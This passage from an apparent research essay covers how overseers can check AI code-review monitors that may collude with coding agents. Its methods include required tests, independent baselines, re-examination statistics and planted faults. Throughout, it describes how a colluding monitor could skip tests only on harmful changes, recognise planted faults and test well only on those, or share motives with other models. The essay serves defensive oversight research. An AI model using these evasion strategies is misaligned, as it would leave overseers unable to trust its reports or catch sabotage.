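### Keeping the monitor's judgement

With a fixed list of tests, a strong monitor loses its main advantage, which is that it can notice something unusual and investigate it. In the inspection experiment, the inspections the regulator chose found more extreme polluters than random ones did, and in simulations they reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The regulator might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants received less than one visit a year.

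But that regulator used its knowledge to find violations, while a colluding monitor can use the same kind of knowledge to avoid finding them. The better the monitor understands the code, the more it can gain from choosing its own tests.

An overseer can get some of both benefits by dividing the budget between required tests and tests the monitor chooses. For illustration, suppose the budget allows six independent tests. Each required test has 40% power, each test chosen by an honest monitor has 60%, and each test chosen by a colluding monitor has none. The table shows the overall detection power for three ways of dividing the budget.

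| Division of six tests | Honest monitor | Colluding monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Six free | 99.6% | 0% |
| Three required, three free | 98.6% | 78% |
| Six required | 95% | 95% |

Replacing three of the tests the monitor chooses lowers power by one percentage point if the monitor is honest and raises it by 78 points if it isn't. The reduction for an honest monitor is larger when the budget is small. With only two tests, replacing one that the monitor chooses would lower an honest monitor's power from 84% to 76%.

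The best division between required and free tests depends on how likely the monitor is to be colluding when the change is faulty. With these numbers, the even split misses fewer faults than six free tests once that probability exceeds about 1.2%, and six required tests miss fewer still above about 16%. The probability could be much higher for faulty changes than for all changes on average if coding agents insert faults when they expect a monitor to let them through.

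The table probably overstates how well required tests work. A catalogue may contain no tests relevant to an unusual change, and six required tests could then have almost no power. The free tests matter most in such cases, but only an honest monitor will use them well.

Tighter rules for the free tests can't solve this. *Constraining to Motivate* (Liu) models an agent that can spend resources to learn the facts before it acts. Removing an option that lets the agent look good without investigating can encourage a well-meaning agent to investigate. But an agent that wants the same outcome regardless of the facts never investigates, because the information is of no use to it. A colluding monitor is in a similar position, so the overseer should assume the monitor's free tests add nothing to the floor.

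Running the required tests first can still help an honest monitor. If the system shows the monitor the results, the monitor can use its free tests to follow up anything odd. A colluding monitor would see the same results, but it could no longer change which required tests had run.

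## Comparing the monitor's tests with those of other investigators

Required tests guarantee some detection power, but they don't show whether the tests the monitor chooses add anything. To find out, an overseer can have another investigator choose tests for the same change and use those tests as a baseline. No published study appears to have done this with an AI monitor that reviews code. The evidence comes from studies of related problems, including a large one on how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack.

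### How to make the comparison

The second investigator should get the same version of the program, task description, tools and testing budget as the monitor. It should not see the monitor's tests, because it might then follow up the same ideas and neglect others, as the AuditBench investigators did when they read summaries of earlier conversations. The overseer should pick the cases for comparison after the monitor has reported, because a monitor that knew them in advance could test those properly and neglect the rest.

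In the permissions example, suppose the baseline consists of two tests. One creates an employee account, and the other suspends and restores a guest account. Both compare the account's permissions with the list for its role. Although the baseline has fewer tests than the monitor's three, it covers a restored account, while the monitor tested only ordinary ones. The overseer can estimate the detection power of each set by running both sets on the same faults, such as the project's past bugs.

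The restored-account test fails and exposes the fault, so the overseer doesn't need an estimate here. More often, the baseline's extra tests will pass, and the overseer will learn only that the monitor skipped tests another investigator thought worth running. Language models' choices of tests also vary between runs, so it helps to run both investigators several times on the same change before drawing strong conclusions from a difference.

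Someone has to classify each test by what it targets, and an overseer who already distrusts the monitor may dismiss a test they would have accepted from a colleague. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a Royal Statistical Society report, discusses this kind of bias in murder investigations of doctors and nurses. It recommends blinding, which means temporarily withholding facts that could bias a judgement. The person who classifies the tests should therefore not know which investigator chose them.

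### Choosing a baseline

If the baseline is a trusted model, the overseer has little reason to worry that the model is skipping tests to protect the coding agent. The model also usually costs little enough to run on most changes. However, it may miss the test that matters. If neither the trusted model nor the monitor tests a restored account, the comparison shows no gap, and the overseer may feel reassured without good reason.

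A human expert may know things that aren't in the code, for example that restored accounts are common because the company suspends accounts whenever staff take long leave. But experts are slow and expensive. A company that could only afford to have an expert choose tests for 50 changes a month might notice if a monitor generally tests badly, but would have little chance of catching one that does so only occasionally.

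A capable model from another developer may be as skilled as the monitor. If it regularly finds better tests than the monitor does, the overseer can't attribute the gap to the difficulty of the work. But this model is also untrusted, and it may share the monitor's blind spots or its motive for investigating too little.

The overseer can also use the monitor as its own baseline by showing it the same code in two separate conversations, only one of which identifies the coding agent that wrote it, and comparing the tests the monitor chooses. The monitor's skill and the difficulty of the code are the same both times, so neither can explain a consistent difference.

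Deleting the coding agent's name may do little to stop the monitor from recognising the author. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards work they had actually written, which suggests that they somehow recognise their own output.

An overseer could check for this by giving the monitor similar code from a different author. If the monitor tests that code more thoroughly, it may be recognising the coding agent's work, or the coding agent's code may seem to need fewer tests. Khullar and colleagues separated these explanations by having several models rate their own and one another's work. Similarly, the overseer could have a second model choose tests for both pieces of code. If only the monitor tests the coding agent's code less, the code itself is probably not the reason.

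Hiding the author does not expose a monitor that tests everyone's code badly. It also fails if the monitor assumes that every change comes from the coding agent it favors. In a company where one agent writes nearly all the code, that assumption would usually be right.

### Comparing averages

Suppose, for illustration, that the overseer compares the two investigators on 100 changes. The baseline tests the permissions code in 80 of them and the monitor in 60. Dividing the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, gives:

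z = (0.8 − 0.6) / √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 3.2

If both investigators tested the permissions code equally often, a gap this large would appear less than 0.2% of the time. The overseer can often get a clearer result by pairing the two investigators' results case by case. If the baseline alone tested the permissions code in 22 cases and the monitor alone did so in 2, then z is (22 − 2)/√(22 + 2), or about 4.1. The formula leaves out cases where both made the same choice, because they don't show which investigator tests more.

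Comparing the investigators on the same changes also avoids mistaking differences between the changes for differences between the investigators. A monitor that receives mostly small changes may run fewer tests than one that receives large ones, even if it is just as thorough. Green and colleagues illustrate this kind of mistake with the case of Jane Bolding, an American intensive-care nurse whom prosecutors tried for murder in 1988. Government epidemiologists had calculated that her patients were 47.5 times more likely to suffer cardiac arrest than those of other nurses, and one of them testified that the chance of so many arrests by coincidence was about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her, finding that the state had at most placed her at the scene. A ratio like this can have many causes besides murder, such as differences between the patients.

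Differences can still arise by chance after matching. Among millions of healthcare workers, a few will have a suspicious number of patient deaths by chance. If an overseer compares the monitor with the baseline on 50 kinds of test, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The overseer can decide in advance which kinds of test matter most, or confirm any gap on new cases before acting on it.

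Looking at the same comparison every day causes a similar problem. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that someone who continuously checks an ordinary significance test is certain to get a positive result eventually, even if nothing is wrong. They instead use a method based on betting, which an overseer could adapt as follows.

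The overseer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the monitor tests the permissions code less often than the baseline's 80%. The stake doubles whenever the monitor skips the test and shrinks by a quarter whenever it runs the test. These factors come from comparing a suspected rate of 60% with the baseline rate. At the suspected rate, a skipped test is twice as likely (40% against 20%) and a completed test is three quarters as likely (60% against 80%). If the monitor's true rate is at least 80%, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the overseer checks it. If the true rate is 60%, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 30 cases.

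These methods work when the monitor often tests too little. But a colluding monitor could match the baseline on every sound change and skip the permissions test only when the change is harmful. If 2% of changes are harmful, its overall rate falls from 80% to 78.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases the overseer needs from each investigator is about:

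n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The overseer needs about 10,000 cases to tell a rate of 80% from one of 78.4%. By then, the monitor would have skipped the test on about 200 harmful changes. Matching the cases helps, but if the two investigators disagree on a tenth of them, the overseer still needs about 3,100, of which about 60 would be harmful. The betting method doesn't solve this either, because the stake in the example would tend to shrink if the monitor's rate were 78.4%.

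### Re-examining work the monitor cleared

The overseer therefore has to check individual cases. In a re-examination, a second investigator chooses tests for a change that the monitor has already cleared, and the system runs them. If a test exposes a fault, the overseer catches it regardless of why the monitor missed it.

The chance of catching a particular harmful change is the share of cleared changes that the overseer re-examines, s, multiplied by the detection power of the second investigator's tests, d. If the monitor has cleared k harmful changes and the overseer picks cases at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

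1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ

The table gives illustrative figures.

| Share re-examined | Power of the second tests | Chance of catching a lone harmful change | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 94% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

An overseer who re-examines a small share of changes has a reasonable chance of catching a monitor that repeatedly clears harmful work, but little chance of catching a single attack. Even with perfect tests, re-examining a tenth of the changes would catch a lone harmful change only 10% of the time. Where one fault could do serious damage, as in code that controls permissions, the overseer may need to re-examine every change.

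Elsewhere, the overseer can concentrate on the changes that look riskiest. Suppose the riskiest-looking tenth contains half the harmful changes. Re-examining that tenth instead of a random tenth raises the chance of catching a lone harmful change from 5% to 25%. But a coding agent that learned how the overseer ranks changes could make its harmful ones look routine, so some checks should still be random.

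*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing which decisions an auditor reviews. Every decision has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which could come from a separate model such as a monitor. The auditor reviews every decision that scores below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest. The goal is for only a share α of all errors to escape review.

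The threshold moves whenever the auditor finds an error. If a random check found the error, the scores have been too high, so the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ, where η sets the size of the adjustments. If the decision was below the threshold, the threshold falls by ηα. If α, γ and η are all 0.1, for example, an error found by a random check raises the threshold by 0.8, which can make the auditor review every decision for a while. An error found below the threshold lowers it by only 0.01.

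This works even if the scores are dishonest. A colluding monitor could give every harmful change a high score, but random checks would find some of those changes and push the threshold up. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of errors. With the same settings, the share is within one percentage point of the target after 2,000 errors, which would take 100,000 changes if 2% of them are faulty. After 20 errors, the bound is 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues suggest a different error measure for cases where errors are rare.

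They also assume that the auditor recognises every error it reviews. A second investigator with 50% power would miss half the faults even if it re-examined every change, and the rule would not count the ones it missed.

The monitor's own advice might still help the overseer decide where to look. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) study someone who must pick one of several options. She can pay to inspect any of them, or consult an expert who knows what each is worth but may lie. Ignoring the expert can be far from the best strategy, because she may have to inspect many options to find a good one. Inspecting only what the expert proposes can also be far from the best, because an inspection may cost more than it is worth. If advice is free, the better of these two strategies guarantees at least a third of the best possible result. But the expert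 in this model wants her to pick something, whereas a colluding monitor would try to keep the overseer from finding anything. An overseer could reasonably ask the monitor which part of a change looks most suspicious, as long as independent checks continue regardless of the answer.

### What happened to the patients whom doctors did not test

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied whether emergency doctors fail to test patients who need testing. They faced the same difficulty as an overseer, since nobody knows what a test would have found in a patient who never had one.

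Mullainathan and Obermeyer used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. After 2.9% of visits, doctors tested for a blocked heart artery, either by monitoring the heart under exertion or by inserting an instrument into the arteries. About 15% of the tested patients were then treated for a blockage. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on some of the patients to predict whether testing would lead to treatment, using 16,405 pieces of information available when a patient arrived. They then applied the model to the remaining patients as a baseline for the doctors' decisions.

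Doctors had tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group, whose predicted risk matched that of the riskiest fifth of tested patients. The doctors may still have been right, because they had information the model lacked, such as how a patient looked. If the predictions were accurate, testing the remaining high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times as many as the doctors' tests had, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered implausible. When they added electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to the model for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. An overseer should be equally careful in interpreting a gap between a monitor and a baseline, since the monitor may have had a good reason to skip a test.

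Mullainathan and Obermeyer settled the question by counting deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of blocked arteries or heart damage among untested patients over the next 30 days. Under common clinical guidelines, doctors should consider testing if the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients but 8.3% among those in the highest-risk group.

The doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in these patients. If they had recognised the danger but judged the patients unsuitable for treatment, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Yet 4.3% of high-risk patients who had received neither a test nor an ECG suffered one of these events.

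The timing of visits provided more direct evidence. Staff on some shifts tested more than staff on others, although their patients were largely similar. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year. Across all patients, extra testing had no significant effect on health, so an analysis of averages would have missed that high-risk patients were tested too little.

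The doctors also tested too many low-risk patients, and 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, paying doctors for each test can explain why they test too much, but only misjudged risk can explain why they also test too little. Doctors seemed to consider too few factors and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. These errors are a reason for caution about human baselines, although more experienced doctors did better. With each year of experience, doctors were 0.58 percentage points more likely to test the highest-risk patients and slightly less likely to test the lowest-risk ones.

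For AI work, the equivalent of a later heart attack is a fault discovered after the overseer has accepted the change. It might appear as a bug report, a security incident, an urgent fix or a decision to undo the change. The overseer could train a model on past changes to predict which changes need a permissions test, using only information available before the review. The overseer would then take the changes that had a high predicted need but that the monitor cleared without the test, and count how many later turned out to have a permissions fault. A high rate would show that the monitor had skipped the test where it was needed, even if the monitor had information that the model lacked.

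The overseer can also run an experiment that the hospital data could only approximate. For a random half of the high-risk changes, the system could run the baseline's tests as well as the monitor's. If users later found fewer faults in that half than in the other, the monitor's tests had been inadequate.

However, later outcomes can take a long time to appear. Okta's login fault was in its system for more than three months before the company found it. The record of later outcomes is also incomplete. Apart from deaths, the hospital study counted an event only if the patient returned to the same health system, so the true rates may have been higher. Deliberate faults in software are probably even more likely to be missed, because a coding agent can choose one that ordinary use won't reveal, and anyone who exploits it has a reason to keep quiet. Later outcomes are therefore better at exposing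 careless testing than strategic under-investigation. Re-examination doesn't require the overseer to wait for harm, but its reliability depends on the quality of the second investigator's tests.

### Weak baselines

A re-examination that finds nothing produces another clean report, with the same limits as any other. Zhou and colleagues explain these limits for audits of AI systems by separating two claims. The first is that the system has no failure mode, which they define as a sufficiently common group of inputs on which it performs below a set standard. The second is that a particular auditor's strategy will eventually find a failure mode. Repeatedly finding nothing can refute the second claim, but it supports the first only if the strategy would eventually find any failure mode that existed. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions when a weak auditor finds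 nothing. Restored accounts might also be too rare to count as a failure mode under their definition.

A weak baseline can also make a good monitor look bad. Suppose the monitor writes one test that creates an account for every role, suspends and restores it, and checks all its permissions. A trusted model might propose six simple tests of ordinary accounts and fail to see why the monitor's test is better. The monitor would then seem to have done less by a count of tests, and perhaps also by the trusted model's assessment.

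The overseer can avoid this by measuring detection power instead of relying on the baseline's judgment. The monitor could also state which fault its unusual test is meant to catch. The overseer's software could then insert that fault into a copy of the program and check whether the test fails. A failure would show that the test can detect the fault, but not that the fault was worth looking for.

### Shared blind spots

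A stronger baseline helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the monitor. In the security benchmark described earlier, all eight models missed the same 23 of 265 flaws. The best model missed 21.9% of flaws and the worst 67.5%. If each model's misses were unrelated to the others', the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would be less than four, even if the other six models had been as bad as the worst. The overlap may arise because some flaws are hard for everyone to find, but then a second investigator is unlikely to find them either.

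Researchers have found similar patterns in other tasks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that comes from being accurate. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models also share more errors if they have the same developer or architecture, which is a reason to choose a baseline from another company.

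Later evidence makes that argument look weaker. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge which of two answers is better, judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised decision models at grading work against a list of criteria. Their errors were correlated too, and combining them gained little. These studies show that an overseer shouldn't assume two models are independent just because different companies made them. None of the studies measured which tests a model chooses, so they don't show how much blind spots overlap in code review.

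Suppose a baseline's tests expose 50% of all faults but only 20% of the faults the monitor misses. How well re-examination works depends on the 20% figure, because the overseer re-examines only changes the monitor has cleared. If the overseer re-examines 10% of them, the chance of catching at least one of ten harmful changes is 18%, compared with 40% if the tests exposed half of the missed faults. With only one harmful change, the chance is 2% instead of 5%.

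An overseer should therefore choose a baseline for its ability to find bugs that the monitor misses, which the overseer can measure on past bugs. A model that finds 60% of all bugs but 20% of those the monitor misses is less useful for re-examination than one that finds 40% of all bugs and 30% of those the monitor misses. If several models clear the same change, the overseer should also give their agreement less weight than the agreement of several independent reviewers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes CorrFilter, a method that discounts agreement among judges whose errors are correlated.

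Shared blind spots may matter less when the monitor is colluding. It might recognise a fault and avoid testing for it, and an honest model with the same abilities could then find the fault easily. Shared blind spots would still matter if the coding agent deliberately placed its faults where all current models tend to miss them.

### Shared motives

An independent untrusted model might also want the change approved. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested, from several developers, sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to. A second investigator with such a motive could, like the monitor, carefully choose tests that miss the fault, and the overseer would see two sets of tests that agree.

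Suppose an honest baseline has 50% power against the faults a colluding monitor clears, but there is a 30% chance that the baseline shares the monitor's motive and has no power. Its average power is then 35%. Adding more models can raise this figure, but never above 70% if they all share the motive whenever the first one does.

The overseer can make collusion harder by concealing who wrote the change and what will happen to the author if the change fails. In the scoring experiments described earlier, lenient scores may have come more from the threat of shutdown than from loyalty to other AIs, so concealing the consequences might help more than concealing the name. The overseer can also choose the second investigator at random from several models after the monitor has reported, so that the coding agent can't prepare for a specific one. Neither measure helps if all the models share a motive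 to collude and can guess what they are looking at.

The overseer should therefore use a trusted model, a human expert or tests drawn at random from a catalogue for some re-examinations. Any of these might find fewer faults than a strong model acting in good faith, but the overseer has much less reason to fear deliberate omissions.

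## Planting known faults to see whether the monitor looks for them

When a re-examination finds nothing, the overseer still doesn't know whether there was anything to find. The overseer can remove this uncertainty by planting a fault, because it then knows the right answer before the monitor starts. In the permissions example, the company could take an old change that handles restored accounts correctly, alter it so that restored accounts come back as administrators, and send it to the monitor like any other change. If the monitor tests only a guest, an employee and an administrator, the overseer knows that the monitor missed the fault and that testing a restored account would have exposed it.

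### Scoring the tests and the report separately

The overseer has a version of the program with the fault and a version without it, and can rerun the monitor's tests on both. A test exposes the fault if it passes on the sound version and fails on the faulty one. Mutation analysis makes a similar comparison to evaluate tests that already exist, but here the fault is in the change before the monitor decides what to test.

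The overseer can then calculate two scores. The testing score is the share of planted faults that the monitor's tests expose, and the reporting score is the share of those exposed faults that the monitor reports. Suppose two monitors each report 35 of 50 planted faults, so counting reports alone would not distinguish them. If the first monitor's tests exposed 36 faults, it tests too little but reports nearly everything it finds. If the second monitor's tests exposed 49, it tests well but leaves 14 of the faults it found out of its reports.

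A monitor may also identify a fault by reading the code, without testing for it. The overseer should count a correct report as a find even then, since the monitor has little reason to test for a fault it has already reported. The overseer also needs to send the monitor some changes without faults, prepared in the same way, because otherwise a monitor that flagged every change would get a perfect score.

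A change with a planted fault may contain real faults too. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the models they altered for AuditBench already had quirks of their own, which made it harder to define success. Rerunning the tests on the versions with and without the planted fault helps. If a test fails on both, it has not detected the planted fault, but it may have found a real one.

### Error seeding

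Programmers have planted faults since at least the 1970s. According to the article *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills described the technique, known as error seeding, in a 1972 report for IBM. One member of a test team inserts a known number of faults, and the others look for as many faults as they can. If they find real faults at the same rate as seeded ones, they can estimate how many real faults the program had:

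total real faults = real faults found × seeded faults inserted / seeded faults found

*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which a team inserts 100 faults, finds 73 of them, and also finds 219 real faults. The formula estimates 300 real faults in total, so 81 remain to be found. This estimate is rough because the team seeded only 100 faults. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 63% to 81%, which would leave between about 50 and 130 real faults.

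The estimate can be off by much more if seeded faults are easier to find than real ones. If the team found 73% of the seeded faults but only half of the real ones, 219 real faults would remain instead of the estimated 81. The estimate can also be too high, since Andrews's study of mutants suggested that faults people insert by hand are harder to detect than real ones.

A dishonest monitor can make the formula badly misleading. Suppose that 1,000 changes contain 20 real faults and the overseer adds 50 planted ones. A monitor that finds 90% of both kinds will find 45 planted faults and 18 real ones, and the formula will correctly estimate 20 real faults in total. A monitor that recognises planted faults could find the same 45 but only 6 of the real ones. The overseer would then estimate that less than one real fault remained, when 14 did. If the monitor found none of the real faults, the overseer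 would estimate that there were none.

### Threat images in baggage screening

Many airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's belongings. The screener gets feedback straight away, and the airport records the share of these images that the screener detects, called the hit rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take more training and pass a test before returning to work.

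Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport, where the average hit rate was 88%, to rate 600 of these images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Sometimes the threat passed through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. Only 8% of images were unrealistic when the system put the threat in a bag, compared with 65% when it put the threat among loose items in a tray.

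Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those with higher hit rates also do better on a certification test. The screeners in the study were looking for flaws in the images, so they may have noticed more than they would at work. More importantly, a screener who recognises fake threats doesn't want to let real ones through, but a colluding monitor could use similar clues to decide when to test properly.

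Planted targets can also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, the target was either a T or an O. The researchers added trials that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. When all the added trials had the same target letter, the students got better at finding that letter in ordinary trials but no better at finding the other.

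In a later experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the students' eyes to separate two kinds of miss, much as an overseer would separate the testing score from the reporting score. Students missed 17.8% of targets without ever looking at them, and added trials reduced this to 12.5%. The added trials had no significant effect on how often students looked at a target but failed to identify it.

AI monitors may not respond like students, especially if they start each review with no memory of earlier ones. But the experiments are still a reason to plant many kinds of fault. If all the planted faults affect ordinary accounts, a good score is no evidence that the monitor tests restored accounts, and the planted faults may not encourage it to start testing them.

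### Deciding when to raise an alarm

Suppose the overseer plants 50 faults and expects an honest monitor to find 90% of them, or 45 on average. An honest monitor will sometimes find fewer by chance, so the overseer needs a threshold. If the monitor finds each fault independently with probability q, the probability that it finds exactly k of them is:

C(50, k) qᵏ (1 − q)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding these probabilities for every k up to the threshold gives the chance of an alarm. The table shows illustrative results for three thresholds.

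| Alarm if the monitor finds at most | False alarm, if it finds 90% on average | Alarm, if it finds 80% on average | Alarm, if it finds 70% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 50 | 12% | 81% | 99% |
| 40 of 50 | 2.5% | 56% | 96% |
| 38 of 50 | 0.3% | 29% | 86% |

A threshold of 40 catches a monitor that finds 70% of faults about 96% of the time, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. It is much less reliable against a monitor that finds 80%. The overseer could catch that monitor about 81% of the time, with a similar chance of a false alarm, by planting 100 faults and raising the alarm if the monitor finds 83 or fewer.

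The overseer also has to know what share of the planted faults an honest monitor would find. If the faults are harder than expected and an honest monitor would find only 80%, an overseer using the threshold of 40 would falsely accuse it 56% of the time. The overseer could estimate the honest rate by giving the same faults to a baseline investigator. But if that investigator finds 45 of 50, its true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. Comparing the two investigators fault by fault, as in the previous section, gives a clearer answer than comparing the monitor with a fixed 90%.

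The total can also hide selective testing. Suppose five of the 50 faults affect restored accounts, and the monitor misses all five but finds 90% of the others. The threshold of 40 then catches this monitor only 47% of the time. If the overseer also raises an alarm whenever a monitor misses at least three of the five, this monitor always triggers that alarm, while an honest monitor that finds 90% of these faults triggers it less than 1% of the time. If the overseer applies the same rule to ten such groups, the honest monitor's chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 8%.

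All these figures are valid only if each planted fault is an independent trial. Ten versions of one bug provide much less information than ten different bugs, because a monitor that misses one version will probably miss the rest.

### If the monitor can recognise planted faults

The main weakness of planted faults is that the monitor may be able to tell them from real ones. It could then test thoroughly when it recognised a planted fault and badly the rest of the time. Its score would measure only how it handles planted faults, and planting more of them would wrongly make the overseer more confident that the monitor is thorough.

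Researchers have measured a related ability by showing models transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which are which. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. In its own study of 12 models and 746 transcripts, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than older models from the same company.

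Suppose a monitor recognises planted faults with an AUROC of 0.89. When it suspects that a fault is planted, it tests properly and finds the fault 90% of the time. Otherwise it runs useless tests. If it is suspicious enough to recognise 90% of planted faults, it will also mistake about a third of real faults for planted ones. It will then find 81% of the planted faults but only 29% of the real ones, and an alarm threshold of 40 out of 50 planted faults will catch it about half the time. With an AUROC of 0.76, a monitor that found the same share of planted faults would find 55% of the real ones. These figures are illustrative and assume that the monitor's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for planted and real faults.

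Imperfect recognition therefore gives the overseer some protection, because a monitor that can't reliably tell planted faults from real ones has to expose some real faults to score well. The published AUROC figures may overstate the problem. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which should bring out more of the ability than a model would use unprompted. Many of their tests were also short benchmark questions, and a single planted fault in a real change might be harder to recognize as planted. The figures may instead understate the problem, because a monitor could become familiar with one overseer's planted faults.

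### Whether models mention or act on their suspicions

Some models say so when they suspect a test, but others may stay silent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, placed models in simulated research jobs where they could sabotage the work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first and 26.5% when it couldn't. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. Yet when the researchers asked directly, the Opus model was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising these tests.

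The results in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) make a model's silence even weaker evidence that it doesn't suspect a test. The researchers examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found a pattern in each that separated test prompts from ordinary user messages, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. The pattern might partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and user messages, so it doesn't prove that the models had concluded they were being tested.

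Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another that found recognising a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

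None of these studies tested whether a monitor investigates planted faults more thoroughly than real ones. A model with no particular goal may carry on as usual when it recognises a test, but a colluding monitor has a reason to behave differently.

### What makes a test look real

Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the task, such as an unusually convenient opportunity for sabotage, from clues in the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously invented output. To reduce the clues in the environment, they closely copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, then had models do tasks taken from the institute's own use of it. When models compared the results with records of real use, most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios in the improved environment still looked more like tests than real use did.

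An overseer who plants a fault in a real change and sends it through the normal review system avoids most clues in the environment that it is a test. The fault itself may still look suspicious, but Souly and colleagues point out that clues in the task matter less if the same tasks appear equally often in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. For example, if a planted fault in the permissions code makes a monitor suspect a test, a similar real fault should too.

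Starting from real work also helped in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026). The researchers cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue them, playing the user and the tools and steering each session towards a situation they wanted to test, such as a task that required editing a locked file. Another model then compared some of the results with other real sessions and chose which looked more realistic. It preferred the continued sessions 42% of the time and the original sessions they came from 43% of the time. Tests built from scratch won only 29% of their comparisons.

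In all 900 continued sessions, no model said outright that it was being tested, and only five expressed any uncertainty about it. This is encouraging, but a model can recognise a test without saying so, and the realism comparison used just ten of the original sessions. Lim and Neo tested whether agents overstep their instructions, so their results don't show whether a monitor would notice a planted fault.

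Repeated editing helps less. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) has a model repeatedly criticise and rewrite each step of a simulated test. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model under test, the rewritten tests looked more realistic than real use in 26% of comparisons, up from 10% without the rewriting. They also followed their original instructions less closely, so an overseer who used this method to disguise a planted fault would have to check that the fault was still there.

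### Choosing and disguising the faults

Past incidents are a good source of realistic faults. If the company once fixed an error in restored accounts, the overseer can reintroduce it in a new change to the same code. OpenAI built new evaluations from failures it observed in a long-running model, and says that improving on them led to safer behaviour after deployment. This is OpenAI's own account and concerns a model's actions, not its choice of tests, but it suggests that evaluations based on real incidents can measure behaviour that matters in deployment.

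Past incidents are also an imperfect source of test faults. A monitor may have memorized a well-known public bug in training, so private incidents are safer to use. A company may also have few or no examples of deliberate sabotage, so someone has to invent them. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ordinary test suites can be too narrow to cover all the uses in which a new model might misbehave. The overseer can reduce this narrowness by picking changes at random from recent work and varying the faults planted in them.

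The style should match as well. Li and colleagues found that models judged transcripts partly by which model had written them. Every judging model found transcripts from Claude models more like real use, and the difference remained after another model rewrote the last few messages. A planted fault written by a person or another model could stand out for the same reason. The overseer can ask the coding agent that normally writes the company's code to write the whole faulty change in a separate conversation, then check that it contains the intended fault.

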